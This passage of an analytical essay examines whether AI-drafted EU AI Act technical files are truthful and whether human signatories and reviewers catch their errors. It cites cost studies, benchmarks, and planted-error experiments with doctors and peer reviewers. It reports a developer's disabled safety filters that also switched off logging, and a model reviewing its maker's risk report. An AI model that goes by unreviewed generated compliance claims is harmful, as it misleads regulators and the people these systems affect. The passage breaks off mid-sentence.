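Młodawski and Wolniak acknowledge that teams may treat the checklists as a formality. They say that the basic framework best suits low- and moderate-risk systems, and that recruitment tools would need more rigorous controls. Their worked example, in which a hypothetical 40-person credit-scoring firm produces a 17-page file, shows that the steps fit together. They have not yet measured whether the method saves time or produces better files.

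Live records also update only part of a file. When the developers retrain the ranking model, the accuracy figure changes automatically, but the sentence explaining why that accuracy is acceptable stays the same until somebody rewrites it. A reader might trust the old explanation more because the number beside it is new. The program could reduce this risk by flagging the explanation whenever the figure moves by more than a set amount, which would also show reviewers where to spend their time.

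### What the first year costs

Small firms have fewer people to do this work by hand. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, provides the usual estimate of their costs. A company of 50 people with one high-risk product would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year if it had no quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had one. Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid regulated AI.

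The researchers started from one expert's figures for a company of 100 people and scaled them down, treating half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed. The same method gives this breakdown for the 50-person company, to the nearest thousand euros:

| First-year cost, no existing quality system | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €60,000 | €120,000 |
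| Outside audit of that system | €24,000 | €49,000 |
| Setting up and auditing an information security system | €47,000 | €47,000 |
| One employee to maintain the system and update the documents | €62,000 | €62,000 |
| Writing the documentation | €10,000 | €25,000 |
| Staff training, notified-body review and annual audit | €12,000 | €15,000 |

Writing the documentation makes up only 5% to 8% of the total. Even if software wrote it for free, the company would still have to pay more than €200,000. If software also did half of the employee's work, the bill would fall by just under a fifth. To make compliance cheap, automation would have to take over much of the quality system itself, which drafting tools alone do not do.

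The estimate also predates the final text of the Act and assumes that outsiders audit the company. The maker of a hiring tool assesses itself, so it could do without those audits and pay roughly €156,000 to €231,000. But Renda and colleagues left out legal advice, for which they found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour.

Critics of the Act have quoted higher figures. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm of the same size. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, rejected another group's figure of €400,000, which probably came from adding a year's maintenance to the top estimate for setting up a quality system. No provider has yet had to comply, so nobody can check these figures against real accounts.

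The same figures support a better argument for automation, that the savings could pay for people to read the files. The hypothetical compliance team that issued 12 files a month needed another 80 hours a month to read them all. At the study's rate of €32 an hour for a compliance employee, those hours would cost €2,560 a month. Documenting a single new product costs a 50-person company €7,500 to €22,500, so software that did the drafting could save enough to pay for three to nine months of the missing reading. Engineers who know the product would charge more than €32 an hour, and the Act doesn't oblige managers to spend the savings on readers. Still, a company that has automated its drafting would have a weak case for saying it cannot afford review.

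### Cheaper compliance and stricter rules

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He counts only the cost of paperwork and analysis, not the cost of changing the product. He reviews the AI Act's compliance duties and argues that current models can at least partly automate all of them, including the technical file and the analysis of training data. Small firms would benefit too, because consultancies using AI could serve them cheaply.

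Ohm replies to readers who think AI makes too many mistakes for this work that such an unreliable technology would need strict regulation anyway. That may be so, but complying with the regulation would then be expensive, and Ohm concedes that his main thesis would fail in that case. He also accepts that software cannot fully automate rules that require people to work together, such as scrutiny by a board or review by a committee. A knowledgeable person's review of a generated file surely belongs in the same category, so it would remain a cost even after drafting became almost free.

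O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI. They place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI. They note that many compliance tasks are done on a computer, such as running safety tests, compiling reports, watching for incidents and writing to regulators. AI agents can do more and more of these tasks, so the cost of reaching any given level of safety should fall. Legislators could then adopt protections that would be too expensive today.

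They call this claim "fairly modest", and it has limits. An agent cannot guard a data centre, and some tests need human participants. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, automation cannot shorten the wait.

Timing is a further difficulty, because a law that takes effect before the tools exist imposes the full cost. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a bill against the unauthorised export of AI models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which:

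- could tell whether a model fell under the law, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each;
- was available to every affected firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily interpret and review.

The numbers are placeholders, but they illustrate what a signatory could learn from such a test. Suppose the test screens 1,000 models, ten of which fall under the law. At the highest permitted error rates, it would flag almost all of those ten and about ten others by mistake, so a person would need to check every flagged model. A clean result would be wrong only about once in 10,000 cases. Someone who signed a statement based on a clean result would therefore have strong grounds for it without having studied the model. The AI Act sets no comparable limit on errors by software that drafts technical files, so a signatory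 who relies on a drafting tool won't know its error rate unless the company measures it.

A trigger also leaves the public unprotected for a time if the dangerous capability arrives before the automated test does. O'Keefe and Frazier admit this, and add that a tool's savings would be hard to measure in advance.

They also suggest rewarding firms that use approved compliance software. Regulators might inspect such firms less often or presume they had complied, and a statute might even protect the firms from negligence claims. The protection would not cover a firm that manipulated the software or gave it incomplete or misleading information. Regulators would have to be confident that the software achieved the intended safety results, and ideally there would be several competing suppliers.

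This proposal conflicts with the principle in the Purolea letter, because a firm with a guaranteed defence has less reason to check what the software produced. If regulators adopt such protections, they could limit the conflict by defining proper use of the software to include review by a competent person.

### Blame afterwards and knowledge beforehand

Purolea was responsible for its documents throughout, but nobody there knew what was wrong with them. A sceptic can therefore fully accept the law on responsibility and still think the signature is meaningless. Liability determines who answers for a false statement after someone discovers it, but customers needed someone at the company to know the facts before it sold them the drugs.

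Defenders reply that people who expect to answer for a mistake look for it in advance, and that the law can punish a missing review before any harm occurs, as the drug rule does. They can also argue that the sceptic asks too much of a signatory, because managers have always signed statements that rested on other people's work. A manager who relies on a competent engineer's test report has good reason to repeat its figures.

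The Purolea letter helps to show when such reliance is reasonable. The agency faulted the company for accepting suppliers' certificates about their ingredients without periodically checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. By that standard, a company may rely on someone else's document if it regularly tests the source. A signatory could likewise rely on drafting software if somebody had compared a good number of its files with the product. This answers the objection only for companies that do the checking, which Purolea did not.

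How far the threat of blame encourages checking depends on the sums involved. Let a be the chance that an unreviewed file contains a serious error, and b the chance that one remains after review. Let p be the chance that outsiders discover the error, F the resulting fine, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing the file saves the company money if

(a − b) × p × F > c

Suppose a small provider faces the Act's maximum fine of €300,000, and a review takes ten hours at €32 an hour, or €320. Suppose also that the review cuts the chance of a serious error from 20% to 5%, and that outsiders discover one error in a hundred. The expected saving is €450, which is €130 more than the review costs. If outsiders discover only one error in 200, the expected saving falls to €225 and the review loses money. At the 1% discovery rate, a large company facing a €60 million fine would save €90,000. Actual fines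 may be far below the maximum, although a company could also lose customers in a scandal.

Better software weakens the incentive to review files. If 2% of unreviewed files contain a serious error and review cuts that to 0.5%, the small provider spends €320 to save €45, so it will be tempted to stop reading them. Yet only 2% of its unread files would contain a serious error, compared with 5% of the reviewed files in the earlier example. Defenders can fairly say that the public is better off, but sceptics can fairly object that nobody at the company has read the files.

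The two sides therefore disagree largely about the size of these quantities, which are questions of fact:

- Are generated files true? If drafting software rarely misdescribes the product, even an unread file will usually be right, and a company that has measured this can sign with some confidence.
- Do reviewers find the errors that remain? The case for human review rests on the gap between a and b, which seeded errors can measure.
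- Does liability make people check? The formula assumes that managers weigh penalties in this way, and the record of court sanctions and financial certifications can test that assumption.
- Do outsiders notice when nobody has checked? Purolea's unreviewed documents came to light after inspectors visited and the company told them about its AI agents. A provider that assesses itself may never receive such a visit.

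## Whether generated documents describe the system truthfully

A file is truthful if its statements match the product the company sells and leave out nothing that matters. How likely a generated file is to be truthful depends largely on where the software gets its sentences. Companies can use four kinds of tool, and they often combine them.

### Where the sentences come from

The simplest tool is a template. A person types facts into a form, and a program inserts them into a standard document. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides three templates for the AI Act, covering datasets, models and finished applications. Each team fills in the template for its part and refers to the others instead of copying them, so a fact about the training data should appear in only one place. The researchers tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human silhouettes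 in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. A template adds little to what people enter, but it reproduces their entries even when they are wrong or out of date.

Extraction tools take facts from development records such as version histories, lists of software components and test logs. Many also compute a fingerprint of the training data, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An inspector can recompute the fingerprint years later to confirm that the archived data are the data the developers used. The fingerprint does not show whether the labels were correct.

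A language model turns notes, a section of the Act and some instructions into prose. Unlike an extraction tool, it can produce a statement that no record supports, such as that staff tested the hiring tool on all age groups.

An agent also collects its own material. To complete Annex IV for a new version, it searches the code, the test logs and perhaps the staff's messages, drafts each section, compares the draft with the legal requirements and looks for whatever is missing. It may find a test result that nobody thought to supply. But because it also selects the evidence, a reviewer who checks every log it cites could still miss a worse result in a log it left out.

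### One declaration, from data file to signature

Bauer Group's *Machine-Readable Format* describes a scheme for generating declarations from a data file that sits in the same repository as the product's source code. Somebody enters the system's name, version, purpose and risk class, and the date of the conformity assessment. Eight more fields, one each for Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 of the Act, take the value "true" or "false". Whenever developers build a new version of the product, a program checks the data file and can stop the build. Other programs use the same file to produce the declaration, the entry in the EU database and the information for deployers.

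Imagine that nobody has examined the hiring tool's training data for bias, but the field for Article 10, on data governance, says "true". People have several chances to catch the false entry:

| Step | What happens to the entry | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fills in the data file | "True" goes in for Article 10 | The person typing, by asking the data team |
| The file enters the repository | The history records the new value | A colleague who has to approve the change and asks to see the bias analysis |
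| The build program checks the file | The entry passes | Nobody, because this step is automatic |
| Software generates the declaration | "True" appears in a column headed "Fulfilled" | A compliance officer who compares the declaration with the technical file |
| The signatory signs | The company declares that the tool complies | The signatory, by asking who did the analysis and when |

The build check may encourage the false entry. One rule blocks the build of a high-risk system unless all the fields for the Act's technical requirements are set to "true". The rule is sensible, since a company should not release a product that fails a requirement, but a developer with a deadline can clear the block by changing one word, which is much quicker than examining the data.

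Blank fields can also make a declaration false. The declaration template from Bauer Group prints "Not applicable" if the data file has no trade name, authorised representative or certificate number, even if somebody just forgot to enter it. The template also has no line about data protection law, which a hiring tool's declaration must mention, so that declaration would be incomplete even if every field were correct.

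The build program would accept Bauer Group's own worked example, a declaration for software that predicts when construction machinery needs maintenance, because it satisfies all the listed build rules. But a lawyer would quickly spot three mistakes. The declaration lists two ISO standards as "harmonised", but they are ordinary international standards. A standard is harmonised only once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. The declaration also gives the Annex III category as 2, critical infrastructure, although the explanation beside it classifies the software as a safety component of machinery. Finally, it names internal control as the assessment procedure, although machinery normally follows the procedure in its own safety law. The example is only an illustration, and Bauer Group marks it as unfinished.

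No language model was needed to produce them. Bauer Group lists documentation among its uses of Claude and GPT, but the example's data file gives its origin as "manual". The company says its project managers maintain the compliance documents, its head of development implements the requirements, and a member of its executive management decides whether to go ahead. The head of development is the most likely of these to know whether a bias analysis exists, and so should see the declaration before anyone signs it.

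### What a program can copy and what somebody must decide

Each "true" in such a declaration stands for many statements in the technical file. Many items in Annex IV combine recorded facts with judgements:

| Part of Annex IV | A program can copy | Somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|
| General description | Version, software components, hardware | The intended purpose |
| Design | Type of model, settings, third-party parts | Why the developers chose this design, and what they assumed about the people affected |
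| Data | Sources, size, labelling and cleaning records | Whether the data suit the people the tool will rank |
| Testing | Scores, dates, test logs | Whether these were the right tests and metrics |
| Accuracy for particular groups | The figures for each group tested | Which groups to test |
| Risk management | The list of known risks and the test results for each safeguard | What misuse is foreseeable, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
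| Changes | Dates and altered components | Whether a change affects compliance |
| Standards | Titles and dates | Whether the company really applied them |

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains what each item requires in a non-binding guide that grew out of a pilot programme with companies. One example in the guide is a system that decides who receives public aid. The provider realised that the system might wrongly refuse a family, and chose to accept slightly more wrong approvals to reduce that risk. A program could copy both error rates from a test log, but it could copy the reason for the choice only if somebody had written it down. AESIA therefore tells providers to record why they made such trade-offs and what the consequences were.

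If nobody recorded the reason for a decision, a language model can supply a sensible one, though the team may have had a different reason or none. An invented reason is harder to catch than an invented test score because there is no log to check it against, and only the people who made the decision could say it is wrong.

Copied facts can be wrong too, usually because they belong to another version of the product. AESIA wants every test record to include the date, the version of the data, the version of the system, the results and the signatures of the people responsible. With those details, a program could reject a score from version 4.1 in the file for version 4.2. In another of AESIA's examples, the maker of a system for staff promotions speeds it up and has to revise the list of software libraries, the user instructions, the diagram of components and the description of the tests. A tool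 that updated only the list of libraries would leave the other three out of date.

A provider may be unable to find out some facts about its own system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on guiding questions for a hiring tool built on another company's language model. That model reads the CVs, scores the applicants and helps produce the shortlist. Its maker may keep technical details secret, yet the hiring tool's provider remains responsible for showing that the whole tool complies. If the provider doesn't know those details, it would have to say so in the file for the file to be truthful. A drafting tool could easily insert a description of how such models are usually trained instead. The description might be correct, but nobody at the company would have grounds for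 it. Punzi and colleagues have not yet measured how well their questions work.

Spain's pilot provided some of the earliest practical experience with these files. In AESIA's examples, software stores the documents and named people answer for their contents. One provider keeps a wiki that names the person responsible for each piece. Another assigns the detailed technical description to its AI developers and the sources of risk to its risk management department. But no company signed a declaration of conformity during the pilot, because the procedure and the notified bodies were not yet in place. AESIA's guide therefore shows how an authority wants companies to prepare their files, but it does not show how accurate the finished files are.

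The English version of the guide also contains a small, fluent mistake. In a passage on ways of selling software, it tells providers to "inform of the duration of the leave". The Spanish word *licencia* can mean leave or licence, and AESIA presumably meant licence.

### Convincing documents about systems that do not exist

A reader without access to the product or its records has to judge a file mostly by how it reads. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how unreliable that is, although it was designed to test whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act. Companies rarely publish their technical files, so the researchers had a language model invent some, which they first released in October 2025.

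The model, GPT-4.1 mini, first generated descriptions of fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. For each system, it outlined several ways of complying with or breaching one of five articles of the Act, then wrote an extract from a technical file to fit each outline. A third of the 120 extracts were intended to show compliance. The raters were six people, a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers. Three of them rated each extract from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply and how plausible the extract was as something a large company in Europe might give its assessors.

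The median plausibility score was 4. Earlier, simpler instructions had produced breaches too obvious to be realistic, so the researchers improved the instructions with help from some of the scorers. This made the extracts more convincing but not more truthful, because the systems they described did not exist.

We can estimate how much a plausible file should reassure a reader. Let T be the share of truthful files that readers find plausible, and F the share of false ones. Finding a file plausible changes the odds that it is truthful as follows:

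odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (T ÷ F)

A median of 4 means that at least half the scores for the invented extracts were 4 or 5. If we count those scores as "plausible", F is at least 0.5. T cannot be more than 1, so T ÷ F is at most 2. A reader who starts out thinking a file is equally likely to be true or false can therefore be at most 67% confident that it is true after finding it plausible. The real gain in confidence is probably smaller, because some truthful files are badly written and newer models write better than GPT-4.1 mini. If readers find truthful and false files equally plausible, they learn nothing from plausibility.

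One weakness of this estimate is that the scorers read extracts about an imaginary system and had no product to compare them with. An engineer who knows a real hiring tool might spot a false sentence about it at once. However, a customer can't make that comparison either, nor can a signatory who sees only the file.

Marino and colleagues then gave the extracts to ten language models and compared the models' compliance scores with the median score of the human experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest overall. It was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 extracts and scored 0.863 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o3-mini scored lowest, at 0.624. It rated 54% of the extracts higher than the experts did and fewer than 2% lower. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its upward bias but worsened its results on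 the other measures.

The human experts did not always agree either. Their agreement was 0.651 on a similar scale, which Marino and colleagues call moderate. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one strict and one lenient, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. For one extract on risk management in credit scoring, one expert gave the lowest possible score and the other two gave the highest. Readers can therefore disagree about whether a file demonstrates compliance even when nobody disputes the facts.

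The experts and the models both assessed whether a system would comply if its description were accurate. A model could do this perfectly and still approve a false file. Given the Nimrod safety case, such a model would have treated the aircraft as having a fire suppression system that it lacked. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that a company might also keep rewriting a file until the model approved it.

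In an older experiment, *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can find gaps in a draft. They turned the Act's documentation requirements into a list of questions and prepared two draft files from open-source IBM examples, one for a system that assesses credit and one for a system that estimates medical expenses. Their first method split each draft into chunks, had ChatGPT score how well each chunk answered each question, and kept the highest score. The second, DoXpert, looked for the passages most likely to contain an answer and used ChatGPT only to paraphrase them.

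Three legal experts judged the same drafts. ChatGPT on its own did poorly, especially on longer documents, while DoXpert's scores correlated moderately with the experts' views. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, and newer models can read far more text at once. But the first method keeps only the highest score, so a good answer on page 3 would hide a contradiction on page 40, whichever model is used. The experiment measured whether the drafts answered the questions, not whether the answers were true.

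All ten models in AIReg-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores do not measure how well the models of late 2026 would do. These newer models would probably agree more closely with the experts, up to the point where the experts themselves disagree. They would then be better at judging a file's contents, but they would also need the product or its records to check whether those contents are true.

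### Testing the product against the file

Some recent software does make that comparison. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote 43 automatic checks that run while developers prepare, release and operate an AI system. They tried the checks on a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and on a system that writes marketing text, then compared the results with audits that experts had done by hand. The software found all eight problems that the experts had found in the chatbot and all four in the marketing system. The chatbot audit took 18 hours of labour instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged.

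One of the problems was that the chatbot's fact sheet became untrue because nobody updated it. The chatbot drew its answers from a collection of texts that staff rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, the share of invented answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The case supports the defenders' argument that documents go out of date when people maintain them by hand. A fingerprint check caught the first rebuild because the collection no longer matched the one in the last assessment.

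Such software also cannot recover information that the developers never recorded. They trained the chatbot on 42,000 pairs of examples but recorded the source of only 67% of them. A program can report that the other third have no recorded source, but it cannot find out where they came from, and any origin that a drafting tool gave for them would be made up.

Paul and Nandy also turn one of the file's claims into a test. They measure how often the system withstands deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and set the pass mark like this:

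pass mark = the higher of (minimum standard) and (claimed level − tolerance)

The claimed level comes from the provider's own technical file. If the minimum is 90% and the tolerance is three points, a provider that claims 96% has a pass mark of 93%. A system that scores 91% then fails, and the provider learns that its file is wrong. Had the file claimed 92%, the pass mark would have been the 90% minimum, and the same system would have passed. The test therefore detects exaggerated claims but does not settle whether 90% is good enough. It does record who chose that minimum and why, so that an assessor can dispute it.

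These results come from two systems. Paul and Nandy do not report how many false alarms the software raised or whether they ran it before they knew what the human auditors had found. The order matters because it is easier to write a check for a known problem. They name "misplaced confidence" as the main risk, since a pass covers only the criteria that somebody has turned into code.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to collect the evidence while a model is being trained. The developer adds a few lines to the training program. Seven small programs then record which code ran, take fingerprints of the data and list the software components, among other things. Another program compares the test results with limits that a compliance officer has set and writes the outcome in OSCAL, a format that the American standards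 agency NIST developed for security controls.

The researchers ran this on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 records. The software compared how often different age groups received a favourable result, and the ratio was 0.286 against a required 0.50. It recorded the failure and opened a task to fix it. For a second system, which labels body parts in CT scans, the researchers report that the software produced 37 rows of results but do not give the scores.

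The credit example also contains an unexplained discrepancy. The results table gives the ratio between men and women as 0.818, which passes because it is just above the minimum of 0.80. The text gives rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a different subset of the data. The software had confirmed that the evidence was in the correct format, but someone has to compare the table with the text to notice that they disagree.

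Much of the rest of the article by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues is still a proposal. They suggest that regulators could read such evidence automatically and that similar software could monitor products after sale. They did not measure how much time the method saves or whether it helps auditors reach better conclusions. The first author founded the company that develops the software, as disclosed in the article.

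### What AI developers do with their own reports

Software that relies on records will miss a fault that also stops the recording. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed such a case in its risk report of August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's filters that block help with biological weapons did not cover the platforms on which contractors rated its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so a safety report generated from those logs would have shown no sign of the problem.

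Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its previous report, published in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". A reader could have checked every sentence of the February report against the logs without discovering the omission.

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had Claude review the draft. The company gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily concealed anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, less time than most people would need to read the report, which is 186 pages long according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary.

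Claude reviewed the draft and called it candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training. Anthropic had also removed all mention of an informative incident that it could have described in general terms. The company printed the criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

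This is a better test of truthfulness than AIReg-Bench because the model could compare the draft with internal records. But it is only one case, and the company's own model was reviewing the company's account of its models, a conflict of interest noted in the review. Nobody had planted errors, so we do not know how much the model missed.

The Next Web describes Claude as a reviewer of the report, not its author, so the episode does not show that AI developers have models draft their safety documents. They may well do so, since Claude already writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, and the staff probably use it for some prose too. But the published text alone would not show which passages a model had drafted, or whether anyone had checked them against the records.

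Outside experts also need more than the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February report. For that review, METR, an independent evaluator, used a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A signatory inside a company can usually get this kind of material by asking for it.

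## Whether reviewers find the errors in documents they did not write

Even a signatory who may ask for any record has to notice which statements need checking. Researchers have tested how well people do this by planting errors in documents. The experiment most like the signatory's situation comes from medicine, where doctors already send machine-written text under their own names.

### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

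Some health systems use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages, all with a draft reply. Four of the drafts were wrong, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how:

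- one misspelt the name of a medicine;
- one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four wrong drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the wrong drafts unchanged. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use and 90% called them trustworthy.

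For each error, at least 65% of the doctors left it in, but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit history would show that these doctors worked on the text, so a company's tracked changes are rather weak proof of review.

The experiment was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and no real patient could be harmed. All the doctors worked from drafts, so we also can't tell how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

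People miss planted errors in human writing too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials of scientific peer review. In one, 221 reviewers at a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and 16% found none. In the other, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% missed that the conclusions did not follow from the results. The doctors' score was therefore not unusual.

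### Why most drafts go unused

Doctors leave most drafts unused, even though they trust them this much. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the figure from 12% to 20%. An earlier pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, also found 20% use after five weeks, with no change in the time staff spent reading or writing.

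Some drafts went unused because the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Other drafts were obviously unsuitable. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 portal messages, in which the AI's replies often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions or relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A doctor can see at a glance that a draft is too long and discard it without checking its facts.

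Use and error detection are separate quantities. The number of wrong messages that reach patients is

N × u × e × m

where N is the number of drafts, u the share that staff use, e the share of those that contain a serious error, and m the share of these errors that staff miss. The New York study measured u, and Biro and colleagues measured m. Take 1,000 drafts, of which staff use 194. If 5% of those contain a serious error (an invented figure) and the staff miss two thirds of them, six or seven wrong messages go out. Low use keeps that number down, and it may also lower e if staff throw away the worst drafts. It does not make anyone better at spotting a mistake in a draft they have decided to use.

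Staff who use a draft usually change something. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits before sending. But an edit can leave the error in place, as the doctors in the experiment showed.

A compliance officer has less freedom than a doctor to ignore a draft. A doctor can write three sentences from scratch, but the AI Act requires a complete technical file, and a company that has automated its drafting may have nobody left with the time to write one. Patients get some protection because doctors use few of the drafts, but a provider that generates all its files gets very little of this protection.

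### Longer and more technical documents

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on a document closer to a technical file. A system of AI agents had built a model that predicts the effects of mutations in proteins, and the researchers generated a scientific paper from the system's records. They then altered the paper so that parts of it misrepresented the code or the logs, and gave eight people an hour each to find the errors. All eight had the paper and the code. Four also had the full records of the work and an audit agent, a program that could search those records and answer questions about them.

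The four reviewers with only the paper and the code reported 21 problems, of which one matched an inserted error. The four with the audit agent reported 33, of which 14 matched. With groups this small, one unusually good reviewer could shift the totals considerably, and the researchers were testing their own product. Some of the unmatched problems may also have been real faults in the paper. Still, the first group found almost none of the inserted errors despite having the code and an hour to read it, which is more than many signatories get.

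The reviewers who had the audit agent did not accept everything it told them. One pointed to a figure that contradicted the agent's claim of a numerical error, and the agent withdrew the claim.

Developers who check code face a similar task. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The model's comments had redirected their attention. An automatically generated list of formatting faults and missing dates could easily draw a compliance officer's attention away from serious errors in the same way.

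In another experiment, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked ratings that a group of language models had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts noticed 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four.

| Reviewers | What they checked | Planted errors found |
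|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Machine-drafted replies to patients | One third |
| 221 peer reviewers (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*) | A scientific manuscript | One quarter |
| 203 peer reviewers (same source) | A scientific manuscript | About one third |
| Experts (*EduPanel*) | Machine-made ratings of videos | 44% |

These rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted, so they don't measure how well people review in general. But they are well below the three in four assumed in the earlier invented examples. Take the small provider that faced a €300,000 fine and a one-in-100 chance of discovery, and suppose each faulty file contains one serious error. If review catches only a third of the errors, it cuts the share of faulty files from 20% to about 13%, rather than the 5% assumed earlier. The expected saving falls from €450 to €200, while the review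 costs €320, so a manager who knew these figures would have less reason to pay for it.

The *EduPanel* rates also give an estimate of how much an expert's approval is worth. The experts approved 90% of the correct ratings and 56% of the wrong ones, so approval multiplies the odds that an item is correct by 0.90 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.6. If 95% of the statements in a file are true before review, a reader can be about 97% confident in a statement that such an expert has approved. That gain is smaller than most people would expect from an expert's signature.

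### Lawyers, accountants and auditors of AI

Experiments that count planted errors are harder to find in law and accounting. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing every year. In each case, whoever filed the document missed the fabrication. The total does not give a detection rate, because some of the filers had no lawyer and nobody has counted the fabricated citations that lawyers removed before filing.

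A fabricated case is the easiest kind of legal error to catch, because a search will show that it does not exist. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect. One described AI tools that cited real cases for principles the cases did not support, an error a lawyer discovers only by reading the cases. A technical file can contain the same kind of error if it cites a genuine test report for a conclusion the report does not support.

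*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents on the working papers of financial audits. The agents were much faster than human auditors, but their work still needed professional review. The researchers noted that the value of the agents' work depends partly on how easily auditors can review it, but they did not measure how many of the agents' mistakes an auditor would catch.

Experts catch some errors that automatic checks miss. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites a study in which experts reviewed ten machine-written manuscripts that an automated reviewer had accepted. In 59% of their reviews, the experts flagged fabricated or unsupported claims. A company that relied on the automated reviewer alone would have missed these claims. The number of errors the experts overlooked is unknown because none were planted in the manuscripts.

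The study closest to AI assurance is about reports on a chatbot's failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to spend 12 minutes making a shopping assistant misbehave, with help from software. One program judged whether the assistant had failed, and another drafted the report. The students submitted 150 of the 160 drafts without editing them. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

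The researchers planted no errors, so an unedited report may have been correct, but there are signs that many were not. The first program flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same category of failure as the program in 264 of those. Yet by the researchers' measure, only 51 of the 310 attempts had succeeded. The two counts may use different standards, but some students also complained that the program flagged harmless replies. The students were novices in a hurry, with no product of their own at stake, so they probably resemble an untrained employee more than a compliance team.

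### What makes detection better or worse

A tool that is usually right may be harder to supervise than a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended on the suggestion:

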